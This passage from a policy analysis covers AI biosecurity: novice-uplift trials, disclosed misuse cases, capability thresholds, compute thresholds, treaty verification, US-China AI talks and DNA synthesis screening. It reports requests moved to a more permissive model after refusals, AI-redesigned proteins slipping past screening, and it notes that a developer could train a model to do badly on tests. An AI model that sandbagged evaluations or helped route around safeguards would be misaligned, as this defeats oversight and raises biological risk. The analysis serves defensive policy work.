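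Some of the advice was also bad. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at one task that began with a planning step, which needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as passing this step, and only 12 of them completed the task, so the obstacle appeared to be hands-on skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%. People who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, so this doesn't prove that good advice would have helped the others succeed.

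The same researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a finding that current models can give accurate guidance through a demanding piece of virology. These results concern the quality of the advice. The most important gap in the evidence is that no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size with the newest models. The 2025 trial is good evidence that chatbots available that summer did not turn beginners into virologists, but it is of little help in judging the models people use now.

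Inexperience may also be a weaker barrier than many people assume. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support. Its designers expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, but 55% of the novices managed it with the internet alone.

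### The misuse cases of September 2026

Evidence from actual users came in September 2026, when Anthropic disclosed five cases of work that could support biological weapons. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. A customer of an illicit reseller used Claude to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other cases involved a mosquito-borne virus, animal venoms and the redesign of toxins. According to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Google reported one case that month, in which a user tried to write a guide to developing a bioweapon.

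Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, called them "chilling examples", as quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic was more careful, describing the people involved as working scientists and not asserting that they intended harm. It judged that Claude's help with the bird flu project was mostly clerical. NTI's Nathan Paxton doubts that anyone can judge intent much better, because the use of a biological tool "tells almost nothing" about what the user wants it for.

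The cases therefore don't show that AI has brought anyone closer to a weapon, but they are better evidence about safeguards. Anthropic's filters kept the bird flu researcher on its weakest models. A reseller whose requests Claude refused began sending them to a competitor's more permissive model, which is an example of the problem of the least careful developer. The cases also involved trained scientists, several with state support, while most company safeguards are aimed at novices. Anthropic's filter did little to impede the work on venoms and toxins because the company had designed it to keep known mass-casualty weapons away from beginners.

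Some sceptics think all of this focuses on the wrong obstacle. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and that AI changes neither the difficulty of using them nor the disincentives. He writes that hardly anyone has ever used one. That leaves out the American anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's attacks on China before and during the Second World War, but the number of attempts is still small. His argument is strongest for governments, which have armies to protect and enemies who can retaliate. It is weaker for a small group that wants to cause a pandemic and doesn't care who is infected.

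### Turning a worry into a threshold

The Beijing scientists wanted no AI system to "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Taken literally, this limit is fairly easy to test, because design is done at a computer and doesn't require a laboratory. But it might be far too strict. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer tasks related to biosecurity. If that counts as a substantial increase in the ability to design a weapon, models from mid-2025 had already crossed the line, and few governments would now agree to withdraw them.

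In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is an improvement on the Beijing text, whose baseline shifts. A tester would ideally check whether a model has reached this level by running a laboratory trial with harmless substitutes, but would still have to decide how many novices must succeed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework's wording because it could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them.

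Even if governments agreed on a number, the trial would be hard to run. Suppose they chose a doubling of novices' success rate. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of people without AI finished the core sequence, so a tester would need to detect a rise to 13.2%. By the usual statistical conventions (an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at the 5% significance level), that would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as that trial had. Timing is another difficulty. The trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out the following February, after developers had released newer models.

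Anthropic has one threshold for help to people with basic technical training and another for novel weapons, which it reworded in May 2026. The old version of the second threshold concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. A model meets the new one only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it looks more like a higher bar, since a model could make a good team much better without replacing the best people in the world. Testers could check for this ability by having specialists grade the model's work on harmless problems without knowing who had done it. But a model that outperformed specialists at every stage except one might still pass as safe, even though an attacker could hire someone for the missing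 stage.

A model that crosses either company's line needs safeguards but can still go on sale. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promises filters, access controls and security measures whatever its competitors do. A vague threshold is tolerable when crossing it leads to extra safeguards, but if it led to an international ban, developers would contest the word "meaningful".

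In *Science* in 2024, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and colleagues called on governments to evaluate models before release if developers had trained them on very large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data. In related work, the group proposed prioritizing a short list of capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, such as designing changes that help a virus spread or escape immunity, and leaving most biology alone. That list is probably the best starting point for a red line, because even a government that wants to protect its drug industry can agree that very few people need help making a virus more contagious.

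Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, replied that producing a weapon is "very complex". She argued that regulators must first understand what biological models can do in real laboratories, Axios reported. This was a strong objection in 2024, when hardly anyone had tested this, and it is still a good argument against banning a model because of a test score. But the evaluations that Cicero's group wanted would produce some of the knowledge she says is missing, so it is a poor argument against them.

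A practical compromise would be to use quick tests to flag models that may need restrictions. A model that scored above an agreed level on questions about the listed capabilities would be restricted unless its developer showed, with laboratory evidence, that it gave little real help. The company that wants to release the model would therefore have to pay for the slow trial. This approach would still depend on shared tests like those that NTI and Concordia AI's working group is trying to improve.

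### Whether to include biological design tools

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots, although *BioTIER* (2026) notes that worry has recently spread to design tools. Regulators have mostly decided which models to examine by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

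By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each unit of training data. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the rule gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion). The company EvolutionaryScale published a figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ for ESM3, a large protein model. Both models are well over the biological threshold of 10²³. Evo 2 would need about four and a half times as much computation to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ and 45 times as much to reach 10²⁶, so a treaty that used either of these general thresholds would cover neither model.

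The lower threshold also has problems. It would cover Evo 2, whose training data was filtered, but miss a much smaller model trained only on viruses that infect people. Someone could also train an open-weight model on the data that was filtered out, using a small fraction of the original computing power. General language models are also starting to do the same work as biological models. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, and that Anthropic does not offer this ability for general use in its most capable model. A rule for models trained mainly on biological data would not apply to Claude.

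In a 2025 experiment that alarmed many people, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. One of the models, the original Evo, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion letters of data. That works out to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, an eighth of the biological threshold.

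The experiment showed that AI can design a whole working virus, sooner than many biologists had expected, but not that it can design one that makes people ill. The team started from a small virus that scientists have studied for decades, and experts chose the designs and did the laboratory work. About 95% of the designs failed. That matters little when researchers can quickly and safely test whether a virus kills bacteria in a dish, but there is no comparably quick and safe way to test whether a virus would spread between people.

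For design tools, it makes more sense to base the line on data and tested abilities, with computing power as a rough guide to which models to examine. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls data a critical bottleneck for AI in biology, so controlling the most dangerous datasets could be effective. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report published in August 2026, told Owens that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". Guerra wants tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can use the most sensitive data and others can't. Tiered access would slow some research, and it can't recall what is already public. But it would restrict a small amount of information about dangerous pathogens without restricting the protein models that thousands of laboratories use every day.

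## Whether an agreement could be verified and enforced

Any new limit would add to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already bans germs and toxins according to their intended use. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire them in types or quantities that peaceful work can't justify. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine, but not to put in a bomb. The ban applies to germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already covers a weapon designed with AI. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, conclude that this broad, intent-based definition can adapt to future technology.

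A use ban would therefore change little for states. It would also change little for terrorists, because the convention obliges its members to prevent such work on their territory, and the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every country to outlaw it for non-state groups. Some countries have never passed adequate laws. A new ban might push them to pass some, but so might more pressure to carry out the existing rules.

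A limit on AI capabilities would go beyond the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers germs, toxins, weapons and delivery equipment but not general AI models. A company that published a model that could help a beginner make a virus would not break the convention, provided it had no hostile purpose. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* argues that treaties drafted for state-run weapons programmes are poorly suited to a world in which universities, start-ups and contract laboratories can all do advanced biology.

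A capability limit might also clash with the convention's Article X, in which members promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Governments that feared losing access to the best models would cite it. Members already disagree about sharing biological technology. At talks in August 2026, some wanted easier access and others insisted on their right to refuse transfers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

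### Why the convention has no inspectors

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other members had no inspectors to send. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. A member that suspects another can still complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

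Verifying an agreement would be difficult, partly for technical reasons. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon. In a collection of essays from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues call transparency necessary but not sufficient to discourage a biological arms race.

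A working group has been trying since 2023 to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that the group had 60 days of meetings over four years to recommend improvements on subjects that members had mostly discussed before without agreeing. By the end of August 2026 it had five days left. When the group met again in Geneva on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group's recommendations will go to a review conference in 2027, where any member can block them.

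The group has made the most measurable progress on a science and technology mechanism, which is probably also the easiest way to bring AI into the convention. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes a trial run of such a mechanism in Trieste in February 2024, for which experts from all five UN regional groups chose AI as the test subject. A standing body of this kind could give 189 governments a common account of what AI models can do in biology, but it could not set a limit for those governments.

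In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the United States had ended the 2001 talks, and Russia called it "brilliant". But Fluegel found no expert who thought AI could close the verification gap by itself, and by that December had seen no further action from the administration.

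Fluegel suggests more modest uses of AI, such as scanning public information for hints of a covert programme and helping poorer countries complete the convention's voluntary declarations. Both seem worth doing, but policing weapons with AI is different from limiting what AI can do. Software might help an analyst notice a suspicious laboratory, but someone would still need permission to inspect it.

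### What an inspector could check

A limit on AI should be easier to verify than the convention in one respect, because only a few companies build the most capable language models and they need an enormous amount of hardware to do it. Inspectors could check developers' test results, the computing hardware used for training, and the release of finished models.

Test results are the most direct evidence of whether a model exceeds a capability limit. A government institute can repeat a developer's tests through a secure connection without holding the model's weights (its trained parameters), much as Britain's institute does now by agreement. A digital fingerprint of the weights could later show whether the company released the same model it submitted. The main weakness is that a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, or make little effort to bring out its full ability.

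Sharing the tests is also risky. A good set of questions about dangerous biology would show an attacker what they need to know, and a rival's military could learn from detailed results where a model is strong. Governments could reduce the risk by agreeing on methods and not sharing the most sensitive questions, but they would then have to take some of each other's results on trust.

Training runs are harder to hide. A frontier run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, in data centres that are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city. But satellites can't show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are processing. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched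 the developer's account of its training.

Suppose a cheat uses 1% of a country's chips for a forbidden training run, and that examining any one of those chips would expose it. An inspector who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only if inspectors know about every chip, including smuggled and domestically made ones. It also threatens the secrets that developers value most, because the snapshots inspectors would examine contain the model itself. Inspections would show that a large run took place, but not whether the model had learned any virology, so inspectors would still need to test the model's biological capabilities.

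The public release of weights is the easiest thing to check, because any government can download the model and test it without exposing anything the developer hasn't already published. But by then it is too late to recall the model. A private transfer is almost impossible to detect, because the files can be small. The weights of Evo, a genome model with 7 billion parameters, would take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fit on a memory stick.

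Most of these methods work poorly for small biological models. A modern AI chip manages very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. The biological model Evo needed about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which 64 chips could do in six days, and many universities own or can rent that many. Question-and-answer tests don't suit such models, because each model predicts something different and the results may mean little without laboratory work. Developers often publish the weights, so inspectors could find many models but would struggle to tell which were dangerous.

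Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* suggests that the difficulty of monitoring open biological models could push governments to cooperate, since they share the risk. That may be true, but they would still need terms they could check. The easiest agreement to verify would cover how the few largest developers test and release their models, and leave small design tools to controls on sensitive data and DNA orders.

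### Lewis's objections

Lewis, who doubts that AI changes much about biological weapons, argued on 31 August 2026 that calls for an agreement were disconnected from reality. He points out that nuclear arms control followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, which badly frightened both American and Soviet leaders, and he sees no comparable shared fear about AI. But the Biological Weapons Convention was agreed without a biological crisis. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, largely because his advisers thought the weapons had little military use, and the treaty was ready within three years. So governments can agree to renounce something they don't much want. This precedent supports a ban on use more than a limit on capabilities, because governments very much want capable AI.

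Lewis also wrote that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. Four days later, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments were preparing their first official talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office, which weakens the objection about China. Russia's interest is harder to judge, because it could praise Trump's verification plan without committing to anything.

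His advice on membership is sound. He would not start at the UN, because every additional government makes agreement harder, or let company leaders negotiate as the equals of states. The Global Call's signatories want broad participation, but two governments could start and others could join later. Companies can help without a vote. Chemical manufacturers advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and trial inspections at their plants helped show what inspectors could do without stealing trade secrets.

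Lewis warns that China might negotiate to slow the United States down. He recalls that in conventional arms talks, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. This is his best point against a capability limit, because any threshold binds the leader first. Supporters could answer it by limiting only the short list of pandemic-related abilities that Cicero's group proposed. The United States would then give up much less than under a general limit on AI, and so would China when it caught up.

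His last objection is that inspection does not work for dual-use biology. Earlier negotiators considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow germs. He also mentions the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons work. The suspected weapon was a nerve agent, which is chemical rather than biological, but the example still shows how badly remote evidence can mislead. The objection is a reason to doubt that anyone could verify a ban on using AI for weapons. It has less force against a rule about testing large models, which would not require inspecting dual-use biological facilities.

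### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The best evidence on whether rivals can agree is what the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did in the following months. Trump and Xi had decided in Beijing in May to open a dialogue on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the last official dialogue had taken place two years earlier. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that meeting went poorly, partly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mainly political and foreign policy officials.

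Before US and Chinese leaders met again in Washington on 24 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the talks to cover both open- and closed-weight models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). This matters for biology because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, and a limit that excluded them would do little to protect anyone. China's foreign ministry, meanwhile, warned against "fear-mongering".

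The summit produced a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet's passage on AI, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), does not mention biology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The theft of a dangerous model, or the discovery that a customer was planning an attack, would be an obvious reason to use the channel, but neither government has publicly promised to use it in such cases.

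Expectations rose a little before the next summit, in Shenzhen. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a useful step towards a shared capability threshold.

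After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). China's official account has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). It mentions neither guardrails nor biology. Bessent described the most specific commitment the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

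The leaders may have discussed bioweapons in private, but these public accounts contain no agreement on them, so describing the "minimum guardrails" as a biological red line is speculation. Rivalry did not stop the talks. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Those restrictions also make hardware inspections difficult to ask for, since Beijing is unlikely to want Americans to count its chips.

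Even two willing leaders would need officials to do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and define thresholds, their endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process". NTI's Nathan Paxton gives a reason to include biology soon: if the United States pulls far ahead in AI and locks China out, Beijing may start to suspect American intentions in other areas, including bioweapons. Each side could then mistake the other's defensive research for preparation to attack.

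### A treaty, a declaration or a promise

Governments could put the same limit into several kinds of agreement.

| Form | Speed | Who is bound | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Usually years | Countries that ratify it | Whatever the text provides, from inspections to nothing |
| Security Council resolution | Weeks or months, if nobody vetoes it | Every UN member | Sanctions, if the Council agrees on them |
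| Political declaration | Weeks or months | Nobody legally; any government can endorse it | Embarrassment |
| Company commitments | Days or weeks | Companies that sign, usually not by law | Bad publicity, and sometimes consumer law if they mislead the public |

People who want a treaty use the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model because it has inspectors and can suspend a member's rights. It took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to enter into force. AI developers would release many generations of models in that time. A treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president can endorse a declaration alone, which is faster, but the next president can withdraw that endorsement just as quickly.

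The Biological Weapons Convention legally binds 189 countries but has less practical power over an AI company than a regulator that can fine the company. A declaration by the United States and China to test their largest models against the same biological threshold, backed by national laws, would probably do more than a universal treaty without inspectors. But a developer in a third country could ignore it. The UN Security Council could widen such a deal by imposing it on all countries without waiting for ratification, as it did with Resolution 1540, but only if none of the five permanent members vetoed the text.

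### Checking DNA orders

Some specialists would rather place controls at the point where a design is turned into physical DNA. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. In synthesis screening, the company compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer is legitimate. Staff examine any match and may ask questions, refuse the order or report it. Screening works regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used.

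Screening has been mostly voluntary. Many large suppliers belong to an industry consortium whose members promise to screen. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. Trump ordered a revision of the policy in May 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July called for real enforcement. A rule tied to federal funding does not cover private buyers who receive none. Britain issued guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening a legal requirement.

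DNA suppliers that screen orders carefully have to pay for experts and may lose impatient customers to less careful competitors, as careful AI developers do. Each supplier also sees only its own orders. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for pieces of a pandemic virus with 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA could weaken screening further unless manufacturers build in similar checks.

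AI creates another gap. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that protein design tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team made none of the proteins, so the study could not show how many would have been harmful. Before publishing, the team warned suppliers and software developers, who improved their screening tools. The improved versions caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. However, this fix depended on well-meaning researchers finding the problem first, and better design tools may require another fix.

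Screening DNA orders can't replace a limit on AI capabilities, because some attackers could obtain a pathogen without ordering DNA and a government can make its own DNA. But screening can catch orders for DNA designed with small tools that inspectors of AI models would miss. A capability limit could support screening by restricting models that are good at evading it.

Screening would also be unusually easy to verify. An inspector can place a harmless test order, as the MIT researchers did, and see whether it arrives. Nobody has to reveal a model's weights or admit foreigners to a laboratory. Governments that want an enforceable agreement on biology soon could reasonably start with a duty to screen DNA orders while negotiating the limits on AI models.
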